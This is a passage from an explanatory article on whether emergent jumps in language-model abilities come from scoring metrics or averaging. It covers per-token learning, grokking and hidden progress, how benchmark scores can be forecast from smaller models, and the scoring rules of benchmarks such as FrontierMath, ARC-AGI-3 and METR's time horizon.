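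The minimum frequency for a fact to be learned therefore falls as 1/M^(α+1). With Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, a model twice as large could learn facts slightly more than twice as rare. The threshold is sharp when all the facts are about equally common. MMLU presumably mixes common and rare facts, which models would learn at different sizes, so the average score would rise gradually. The theory can therefore explain how a jump survives a continuous metric, but not why MMLU stayed flat for so long.

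A model can also change abruptly without the change showing up on the usual benchmarks. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models repeatedly switched between ways of behaving during pre-training, as measured by the paper's own tests. The switches remained when the metric was the difference between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. Performance stayed stable throughout on ten common datasets covering sentiment, topics, maths word problems and general knowledge.

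## Can a smooth average hide real jumps?

The choice of metric can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but averaging can also hide real jumps. A smooth loss curve doesn't prove that a model's skills improve gradually, because many skills can each appear abruptly at different model sizes while the average loss over all of them falls smoothly.

### Ten skills that switch on one at a time

Suppose a test text depends on ten skills, each of which affects a tenth of the tokens. When a model gains a skill, the loss on each token that depends on it drops from 3 to 1 in a single jump. The first skill appears at 2 million parameters, and each later skill requires twice as many parameters as the one before.

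| Parameters | Skills switched on | Loss on the sixth skill's tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 million | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 16 million | 4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 64 million | 6 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 256 million | 8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,024 million | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |

The averages lie on a straight line when plotted against model size on a logarithmic axis, although no skill improved gradually. A second model series, in which the loss on all ten skills fell by 0.2 with every doubling in size, would have exactly the same averages. The two series differ only in their losses on individual skills. At 64 million parameters, the first has six skills at a loss of 1 and four at 3, while the second has all ten at 1.8.

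Smooth pre-training loss is evidence against a sudden change in most of what a model does. If five of the ten skills switched on at 64 million parameters, the average would drop by at least 1.0 at that size, which is half of the total fall. Smooth loss is much weaker evidence against sudden changes in the skills that benchmarks test, because sums and exam questions make up a small share of general text. If the loss fell by 2 on one token in a thousand, the average would fall by only 0.002, even if those tokens covered every skill that several benchmarks test.

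Barez and colleagues describe a real change that was just large enough to see. Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The difference changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. A change like this could raise many few-shot scores at once while barely affecting the pre-training loss.

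Learning skills at different times can also produce a loss curve with the shape of a scaling law. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, starting with those they use most often. Suppose the k-th most common chunk has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), and each missing chunk adds the same amount to the loss whenever it is needed. After a model has learned the first n chunks, the remaining ones add a loss roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If n grows in proportion to model size, this has the same form as Kaplan's formula, where α is 0.076.

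Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets but found only tentative support for it in language models. The smooth curve can't confirm their theory, since other theories predict it too. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks, but its model suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

### The loss on single tokens

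Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for these hidden steps in more than 110 training runs on real text. The runs included a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, 50 smaller runs on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens. The largest model was therefore not the one trained on the most text.

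They followed the loss on individual tokens, each in a fixed context. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, fell within a limited interval and levelled off again. They fitted each curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the model scale. The loss starts near ℓ_post + Δ and ends near ℓ_post. The learning time τ is where half of the fall has happened, and λ sets how sharp the fall is. The middle 80% of the fall spans 4.4/λ on the a axis.

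A sigmoid is continuous, so "stepwise" here means that the loss falls mostly within a narrow range, not that it skips from one value to another. A sigmoid with a small λ also fits a slow decline quite well, so the evidence for steps comes from how narrow the fitted falls are. Wang and colleagues use the sigmoid as a simple way to find the main fall in a noisy curve and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

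The steps are also modest. The median fall in loss was about 0.8, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.3, for example from 20% to 45%. For many tokens, a rise of that size is a better guess rather than a new ability.

To find out what gives the overall curve its shape, Wang and colleagues replaced each token's own fall with an average one, g, centred on that token's learning time. If p(τ) is the distribution of learning times, then:

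rate of fall in the average loss at a ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

The average falls quickly when the model is learning many tokens and slowly when it is learning few. Most tokens were learned early, with a long tail of later learning times that roughly followed a power law. The reconstructed rate closely matched the measured rate along all three axes.

Some of this agreement is guaranteed, because the overall loss is the average of the token losses. The result is still informative because the reconstruction used the same shape for every token's fall in loss, and the spread of learning times was enough to reproduce the curve. The result also held in a much smaller model with 19 million parameters. Across four combinations of training data and tokeniser, the reconstruction had an R² between 0.955 and 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match.

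An artificial task in the same paper closely resembles the ten-skill example. A small model learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common in its training data. It learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last, yet its overall loss fell roughly in a straight line. Because the researchers controlled the mix of lengths, this task gives cleaner evidence for the averaging argument than the runs on ordinary text.

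On real text, the model on average learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages first, then those in mathematics and factual text, and those in reasoning problems and code last. The average fall had nearly the same shape in every category. Abrupt learning of single tokens therefore gives no reason to expect benchmarks in different subjects to jump together. Their scores should rise at different times, and much of each rise should be smoothed out because the questions within a benchmark also have different learning times.

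The timing of a jump can change, however. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text whose tokens a model was about to learn, the model's validation loss fell 11% faster. In the arithmetic task, extra examples of a chosen kind made the falls come earlier but didn't make them steeper. A change in the training data could therefore bring two jumps closer together or move them apart without changing how abrupt either is.

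### Examples that improve together

Tokens whose losses fall at the same time may depend on the same skill. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) used this idea to search for skills without naming them in advance. They recorded the loss on each example throughout training and grouped examples with similar loss curves.

Grouping by loss alone misses some skills, because one example may need several of them. The digit 4 in 27 + 18 = 45 requires adding 2 and 1 and also carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Two skills can also appear at the same time and merge into one group. The researchers therefore divided up each change in loss by direction in the space of the model's weights. Their method, POLCA, rests on an approximation:

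change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss along the direction × distance the weights moved along it)

The change in an example's loss during training can be split into contributions from different directions in weight space, with a correction for curvature. If movement along one direction lowers the loss by 0.30 while movement along another raises it by 0.20, the loss falls by only 0.10 overall. A sudden change along the first direction can therefore be hard to see in the total.

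They tested the method on a model with 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions, but the best cluster for carrying contained only 51% carries. That is little better than chance, since a carry reaches the tens digit in 45% of random sums and the hundreds digit in about half. With POLCA, the best cluster contained 97%. About 36% of the POLCA clusters had a sudden change after the overall loss had flattened, compared with none of the clusters based on ordinary loss.

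The same method found grammatical groups, such as the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause, in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Along one direction, the loss on one kind of noun phrase fell while the loss on a similar-looking kind rose. An average can also hide change this way, because opposite movements cancel even when they happen at the same time.

The addition result is stronger than the Wikipedia result because the researchers knew which digits involved a carry. In the Wikipedia experiment, they chose the final labels partly by hand, which leaves more room to see a pattern in a mixed group. They also discarded directions along which the average loss rose, and examples whose loss rose along a given direction. The results also depend on the choice of directions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice an open question.

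A jump along one direction also isn't necessarily a jump in the model's ability. If movement along another direction offsets it, the model's answers may hardly change, and no benchmark would detect the jump. POLCA is therefore better evidence of abrupt changes during training than of hidden jumps in ability.

### When the loss jumps but the weights change gradually

A sudden jump can also hide smooth progress. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a puzzle called sparse parity. The input is a string of random values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a few of them. The network has to discover which ones matter. If 3 of 50 values matter, there are 19,600 possible sets.

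A network that uses only two of the three relevant values is right exactly 50% of the time, the same as guessing, because the third value flips the answer half the time. In most of the networks, both the error rate and the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The weights attached to the relevant values had been growing throughout the flat stretch.

The timing suggests that this was not a lucky find after a long blind search. A blind search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million training runs did. Barak and colleagues also showed mathematically that, in several settings, the first training signal already differs slightly for the relevant values. Training amplifies this difference step by step. For an idealised network with a long input, they proved that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before the network solves the puzzle.

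Two of the network designs had no plateau, and their error fell roughly in a straight line from the start. So whether learning looks abrupt depends on the network's design as well as on the task and the metric.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found gradual progress inside a network in a different setting. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to solve new ones only much later. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The transformer soon got the training examples right, which were 30% of all possible pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

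The researchers examined the finished network and found that it represents numbers as rotations around a circle and adds them by combining the rotations, using waves of five frequencies. They then measured two quantities at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only those five frequencies contribute to the answer, so it falls as the rotation method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

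| Passes through the data | Loss on new pairs | What the two measures show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Excluded loss falls and restricted loss stays high, as the network memorises |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, as the rotation method forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off and restricted loss keeps falling, as the network sheds its memorised answers |

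The sudden drop came after the network had built the method, when weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with it. Restricted and excluded loss both depend on knowing the five final frequencies, so the researchers couldn't have calculated either loss during training without first finishing a run. They also say they have no general way to predict when such a drop will come.

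Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post by Boaz Barak, compares both cases to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The analogy suits exact match better than parity. Anyone watching the athlete can measure the height, just as edit distance can pick up partial progress in a model's written answer. In the parity puzzle, progress is visible only in the weights for most of training. The outputs contain almost no sign of it, so a finer score for the answers wouldn't help.

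There is less evidence from language models. Barez and colleagues cite Zucchet and colleagues (2025), who found that the attention patterns a model uses to recall facts formed during a plateau, before its performance improved rapidly. Barez and colleagues also warn that no study has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale pre-training, where models see far more text and repeat it much less. Hidden progress could plausibly explain flat stretches in language-model scores, but researchers can't assume that it does for a given benchmark.

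### Continuous metrics as a shared source of error

Whether a change looks abrupt therefore depends on what is measured and how much the curve averages over. The metric explanation can still be right, because averaging smooths pass/fail scores too. If a benchmark's accuracy jumps while a continuous metric on the same questions doesn't, skills that switch on at different model sizes usually can't explain the difference.

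Exact match on long answers is an exception. Suppose a model masters one digit of a five-digit answer at each of five sizes and gets every digit it hasn't mastered wrong. Its edit distance falls evenly from 5 to 0, while its exact-match score stays at 0 until it masters the last digit. The edit-distance curve looks like gradual learning and the exact-match curve looks like one jump, but the model has made five abrupt gains. In the addition model that Kangaslahti and colleagues trained, the digit positions had clearly different loss curves. The smooth edit-distance curves for GPT-3, which came from only four models, could reflect either staggered gains like these or gradual improvement on every digit.

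The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. Suppose a researcher rescores ten benchmarks by average log-likelihood and gets ten smooth curves. If models learn the questions in each benchmark at widely different model sizes, averaging would smooth all ten curves even if the models learned each question abruptly. The curves would then not be ten separate pieces of evidence for gradual learning, because their agreement would come partly from the shared averaging, just as a shared pass/fail metric can make ten benchmarks look flat.

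Continuous metrics can also all stay flat while a model is making progress, as loss and error did in the parity puzzle. So although Du et al. found a flat stretch on MMLU under several metrics, the models' internal workings may already have been improving.

Plotting each question separately across many closely spaced models would show how much of the smoothness comes from averaging. Wang and colleagues have published loss curves for a million tokens, but the tokens come from the kind of text used in pre-training, so the curves can't show which benchmark questions models learn at the same time.

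## Can the jump be predicted, and does it still matter?

Even if a benchmark improves smoothly under some metric, its pass/fail score may not have been predictable. Researchers measure smoothness on models that already exist, and they can look for a smooth metric after seeing a jump. To forecast a score, they have to extend the curve to a model nobody has trained yet and then convert the result into a pass/fail score.

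A small error in extrapolating the loss curve can become a large error in the predicted score. Suppose a task has 20-token answers and the per-token loss halves with each tenfold increase in model size, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. By the p^k formula, these three models score about 0%, 0.03% and 2% on exact match. If the halving continues, two models later the loss is 0.05 and the score is 37%. If the loss starts to level off and only falls to 0.13, the score is 7%. Both continuations are smooth, and we can't tell from the three existing models which is right.

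### When only the right answer counts

Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under a softer metric, but he argues that the jump still matters because people want an exact match on many tasks. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit seems unhelpful for testing whether a model can add, and any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary. Researchers also work to improve whatever metric a benchmark uses, so he thinks the metric should measure the behaviour they care about.

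He makes an exception for a smooth substitute that could forecast the pass/fail score, which he says would be very significant. As of 2023, he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He and his colleagues had found that loss improved in models whose scores were still flat, but they couldn't use this to predict from small models when the scores would rise. He suggested testing the idea by measuring the loss and accuracy of several small models, predicting the loss of a large one, and converting that loss into a score.

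His argument is strong for sums, but weaker for tasks where a nearly right answer is useful. A translation with one clumsy phrase is almost as useful as a perfect one, so a continuous metric may better reflect what its reader wants. The argument also addresses only whether a jump matters, not what caused it, and a jump can matter to users even if it comes entirely from pass/fail scoring.

Boaz Barak argues in Windows on Theory that many real tasks are also all-or-nothing. In a long chain of reasoning, one wrong step can throw off everything after it. Suppose a job has 50 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent. If the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, the job's success rate rises from 8% to 61%. Whatever metric researchers used, a user would see a model that nearly always fails replaced by one that succeeds more often than not.

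Barak adds that people may not know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it. Even if they can predict a model's loss precisely, they may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can't.

The rise is less sharp if the model can correct its own mistakes, or if a person checks each step. Barak's argument therefore applies best to long tasks that a model has to finish without help or a second attempt.

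Schaeffer was more optimistic about prediction. In May 2023, Stanford HAI quoted him as saying of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". This goes well beyond his experiments, which rescored the answers of existing models. Predicting an ability requires testing for it with a metric that improves early, and having a reliable way to convert that improvement into a success rate. A year later, a paper he wrote with a larger team described predictable scaling of such abilities as still "elusive".

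### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In that 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for where predictability breaks down. They used five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The models ranged from 70 million to 13 billion parameters, and most families had many checkpoints. Pythia had eight sizes with eight checkpoints each. The researchers scored every question separately and measured how closely each score tracked training computation.

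Converting the right option's log-likelihood into a probability keeps the models in the same order, so it doesn't affect rank correlations. Correlations start to weaken when the software rescales the probabilities of the listed options to sum to 1, because the result then also depends on the wrong options. On ARC Challenge, this step cuts the proportion of closely correlated questions from about 90% to about 40%. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen on a question with two options. The right option's share is its probability after rescaling.

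| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 2% | 10% |
| Probability of the wrong option | 1% | 15% |
| Log-likelihood of the right option | −3.9 | −2.3 |
| Share of the right option | 67% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.72 |

The rest of each model's probability goes to text that isn't among the options. The larger model gives the right option five times as much probability as the smaller model does, but the wrong one fifteen times as much. Its log-likelihood improves while its accuracy and Brier score get worse. So a continuous metric can still be hard to predict.

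The metrics kept the same order across most benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations, with log-likelihood tracking computation best and accuracy worst. This order held in at least 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the correlation coefficient.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because accuracy isn't a simple average of probabilities. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only when one of them has enough to compete with the right option. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. This may be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But among questions with the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

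However, a benchmark's average may still be predictable even if the correlation on single questions is weak. An insurer can forecast the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn. The 2024 paper explains why single questions are hard to forecast, but only forecasts of whole benchmarks can show how much this affects our ability to predict their scores.

### Early forecasts of pass/fail scores

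The best-known early forecast was of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a model passes if its code works. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company registered its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows results for the third-easiest group, where a power law fitted to the smaller models predicted GPT-4's result very accurately. According to *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, the forecast extrapolated across a 1,000-fold increase in computation.

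The method predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the benchmark score. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 1% have the same average logarithm as two problems with pass rates of 9.5% each, but their average pass rate is about 45% rather than 9.5%. Sorting the problems by difficulty reduces this ambiguity. The method also needed smaller models that already solved the problems often enough to give a measurable pass rate, so it didn't predict a rise from zero.

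The same report describes a task on which extrapolation would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The task, Hindsight Neglect, came from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse, but GPT-4 reversed the downward trend. Wei considers this a clear example of emergence and doubts that a different metric would make it look smooth or predictable. He contrasts it with GPT-4's predictable results and says some behaviours can't be predicted even from models with half the computation.

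Hu and colleagues extended forecasts to much lower pass rates with PassUntil, which generates answers until one passes. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, credit the method with accurate predictions for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, but say it requires a prohibitive amount of computation. It also works only if the model samples its answers at random, because a model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answer every time. On the tasks where success rates accelerated with model size, a forecast with a fixed exponent would have been too low.

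Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to forecast a jump while every available model was still at the floor. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they trained checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model further on examples of a task. The more examples they used, the weaker the checkpoint at which the score began to rise. They fitted this shift with the formula

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

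where E is the pre-training loss at which the score leaves the floor, D is the number of training examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt then gave an estimate of when a model would acquire the ability without further training. The researchers checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The estimated loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. The researchers held back the most capable small checkpoints to find how far ahead the method could predict the onset. The lead, measured as a multiple of computation, was 4.3 on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on the grammar test CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

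An error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to a large error in model size. The researchers made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that scores would start to rise when the loss was about 0.15 lower, which they estimated would take roughly 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), or 4.6 times as many. At that rate, an error of 0.1 would put the onset at nearly three times the right size, or about a third of it. They couldn't check the APPS forecast because it concerned a Llama 2 model larger than any available.

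A fourfold lead is also smaller than the gaps between models in the series that produced many of the 2022 jumps. The largest GPT-3 model used about 14 times the computation of the next largest, so a method with this range couldn't have used the smaller model to predict a jump in the larger one. The paper notes that policymakers need time to prepare for dangerous abilities such as deception or help with biological attacks, and that high-stakes cases may require much more warning. The method also predicts only when a score will start to rise, not how high it will go.

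### How large are the errors now?

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18, or 39%, closely followed a simple formula linking loss to score. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, were noisy, showed no trend or followed an S-shaped curve.

Small differences in set-up could change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean trend in another's. Both groups had trained on some of the same text collections, but they used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one group's results, but those models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one.

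The 39% is the share of curves that had a particular shape, not a success rate for forecasts. An S-shaped curve counted as a failure, even though a different formula might predict it well. The result is still good evidence that a formula that works on one benchmark may not work on another, or even on the same benchmark in another laboratory.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got better results from a more uniform set of 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Their average error over twelve benchmarks was about 2 percentage points, but errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. GSM8K is also the only one of the twelve on which Du et al. had found a long flat stretch before scores rose. A small error in points can still be large relative to the score. On LBPP, a programming benchmark with low scores, the forecasts were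 off by only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the actual score.

The Apple team also ran essentially the test that Wei had proposed. They first predicted the log-likelihood of the right answer from training computation, then converted it into accuracy. This two-stage method was off by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 points when they extrapolated accuracy directly. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage growing in the second. So pass/fail scores were fairly predictable on these benchmarks, and predicting them through a smoother metric was less accurate.

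Direct extrapolation needs a score that has already started to rise. The team found that forecasts became reliable only beyond a certain amount of computation, which differed by task. When they trained models on web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so the formula had no rise to fit.

Forecasts that predict ability from loss also assume that models with the same loss have the same ability. Xu and colleagues found that, at the same training loss, smaller models could beat larger ones on C-Eval, and models trained with a constant learning rate did better on GSM8K than models whose learning rate declined. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that loss corresponds to ability even when model size, design and tokeniser change, provided that the training data stay the same. The two findings conflict, though Xu and colleagues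 illustrate each exception with only one benchmark.

Xu and colleagues, at ByteDance, instead forecast different kinds of question separately. They collected 100 answers to every question from each of several small models, and grouped questions whose pass rates rose in similar ways. For each group, they fitted accuracy y to training computation C:

y(C) = g + (1 − g) × exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here g is the score from guessing, a and b set how accuracy rises, and c limits how high it can go. Grouping matters because a single curve for easy and hard questions together has the same averaging problem as GPT-4's log pass rate. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the forecasts had an average error of 1.55% over eight benchmarks, including MATH, BBH and MMLU-Pro.

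This is a very good result for such difficult benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the method can predict when every question will become solvable. The researchers discard groups of questions on which the small models show no useful trend, forecast the score on the rest, and use that forecast to estimate the full score. The estimate depends on the hard questions keeping a stable relationship to the easier ones. If small models failed every question on a benchmark, there would be no predictable group to forecast from.

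*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict future scores instead of using a fixed formula. The network uses the loss on each token, because averaging the losses hides which tokens are improving. It was 44% better than an S-shaped scaling law at predicting accuracy across 66 tasks. This shows that average loss leaves out useful information, but the 44% is a relative gain, so the remaining errors could still be large.

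### A smooth substitute that helps

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* provides the best evidence that a smooth substitute can forecast pass/fail scores. Its method gives a model an expert's solution and checks how well the model predicts each token. One measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. The measures can give more weight to rare tokens or to tokens the model is uncertain about. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict parts of an expert's solution, so these measures can improve before accuracy does.

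The researchers tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. They used the first 80,000 training steps to forecast its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The table gives the forecast error in percentage points for five of the ten benchmarks and the average over all ten.

| Benchmark | From the expert-solution measure | From general loss | From computation |
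|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new measure more than halved the average error, but it gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers chose from 80 candidate measures using only early checkpoints. All ten forecasts are for one model at one final checkpoint, so a few errors close to zero may be luck. Forecasting 18-fold ahead within one training run is also easier to set up than forecasting for a larger model, and the paper leaves open whether the same pattern holds across model sizes.

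This result partly answers Wei's objection by showing that a continuous measure can improve forecasts of multiple-choice accuracy. But the method still has to estimate from early checkpoints how the measure converts into accuracy, and it can't do that if accuracy hasn't changed at all across those checkpoints.

For harder tasks, the researchers have so far forecast only the substitute measures, and they say they haven't demonstrated forecasts of the scores themselves on hard reasoning benchmarks. On six benchmarks of competition mathematics, programming, graduate-level science and professional knowledge, the substitute measures followed smooth curves up to about four times the computation used for fitting, with an average error of 3% of each measure's range.

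## Do today's leading benchmarks share a scoring rule?

Developers now report different benchmarks from those in the 2022 catalogue, but most still give each item full credit or none. Scores on two of the current benchmarks rose from about 5% or less to well over half within 14 months. Pass/fail scoring may explain part of the rise, but one of the two gives partial credit.

### What earns credit

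| Benchmark | Task | What earns credit | Pass/fail per item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | A correct final answer | Yes |
| SWE-bench | Fixing bugs in real software | A code change that passes the tests | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | An answer that matches the reference | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles on coloured grids | A grid that is right in every cell | Yes |
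| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | Completed levels, with less credit for extra actions | No |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long jobs on a desktop computer | The whole job (strict score) or verified progress (partial score) | Strict score only |
| METR time horizon | Mostly software tasks timed on people | Success on a task, converted into a task length | Yes, but the final figure is continuous |

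FrontierMath has the simplest scoring rule. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI says a typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, starts from pass/fail results but ends up with a continuous figure. It times skilled people on each task, records whether a model succeeds, and fits a curve of the form

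P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time the task takes a person, σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for token losses, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that it comes from the same fitted curve, so it isn't a second measurement.

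METR's time horizon can lengthen gradually because its tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours, so a slightly better model passes a few more of them. If every task took a person eight hours, scores under the same rule would stay near zero for years and then rise steeply. The range of difficulty therefore matters as much as the rule for scoring each task.

### Release dates instead of model sizes

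The experiments on the metric explanation mostly compared models within one series, which differed mainly in size or training length. Charts of the newer benchmarks usually plot scores against release date and include models from several companies, which rarely publish parameter counts. Between releases, a company may change the training data, let the model reason for longer, or give it new tools.

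The earlier results therefore apply here only by analogy. The formula p^k still shows how a steady gain in reliability per step could produce a steep rise in finished tasks. But scores are now plotted against release date instead of model size, and no scaling law predicts that reliability will improve smoothly from one release to the next. Researchers could rescore the new models' answers with a softer metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with GPT-3's sums. That would show how the metric affects the curve across successive products, but not whether an ability appears abruptly with scale.

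### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on the original 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

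The two scores come from different test sets. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Two of the remaining 43 are public, and a score of 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private ones.

The corrections can explain only a little of the rise. If all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right in 2025, a score of 5% on the 50 problems would be about 8% on the 31 sound ones. The faults would have mattered more for a strong model, which could then have scored at most 62% on the old set.

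The score rose from 5% to 97.6% in more than one step. GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in October 2025, solved six problems (13%) in one run and eight (17%) over two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then used for testing. Five of the eight solved problems were among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, so prior access doesn't seem to explain that result.

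### ARC-AGI-3 rises despite partial credit

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula

level score = (actions a typical person needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A model that finds a shortcut can get at most 115%. The score for each game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and the total score is the average over all games.

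So the benchmark gives partial credit, but very little to a weak player. In a five-level game, a model that completes only the first two levels at human efficiency gets 3/15, or 20%. If it needs twice as many actions as people do, it gets 5%. If a model completes every level but less efficiently than people, its score quadruples each time it halves its total actions, until it reaches human efficiency. Steady gains in efficiency would therefore produce a steep rise in scores, even with partial credit.

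In a post on the forum GreaterWrong, momom2 called the metric close to binary in practice because it penalizes any play worse than a good human's. The formula isn't binary, since a model at half human efficiency still earns a quarter of the credit. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that leading models show "a more binary-like pattern", in which a model that has worked out how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as people do. If so, most level scores are close to either 0 or 1 because of the models' behaviour, not the scoring rule.

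The table gives scores on ARC Prize's own test set-up. The first is ARC Prize's revised figure for the launch. The newsletter writer Alberto reports the second and third in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the fourth.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July 2026 | 1.5% |
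| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

ARC Prize has also changed the scoring since the launch, replacing the second-best person with the median person as the human baseline for each level. If the second-best person needed 10 actions, the median person 15 and a model 30, the model's score for that level would rise from 11% to 25%. A change of this size might roughly double a low score, but the record rose 125-fold.

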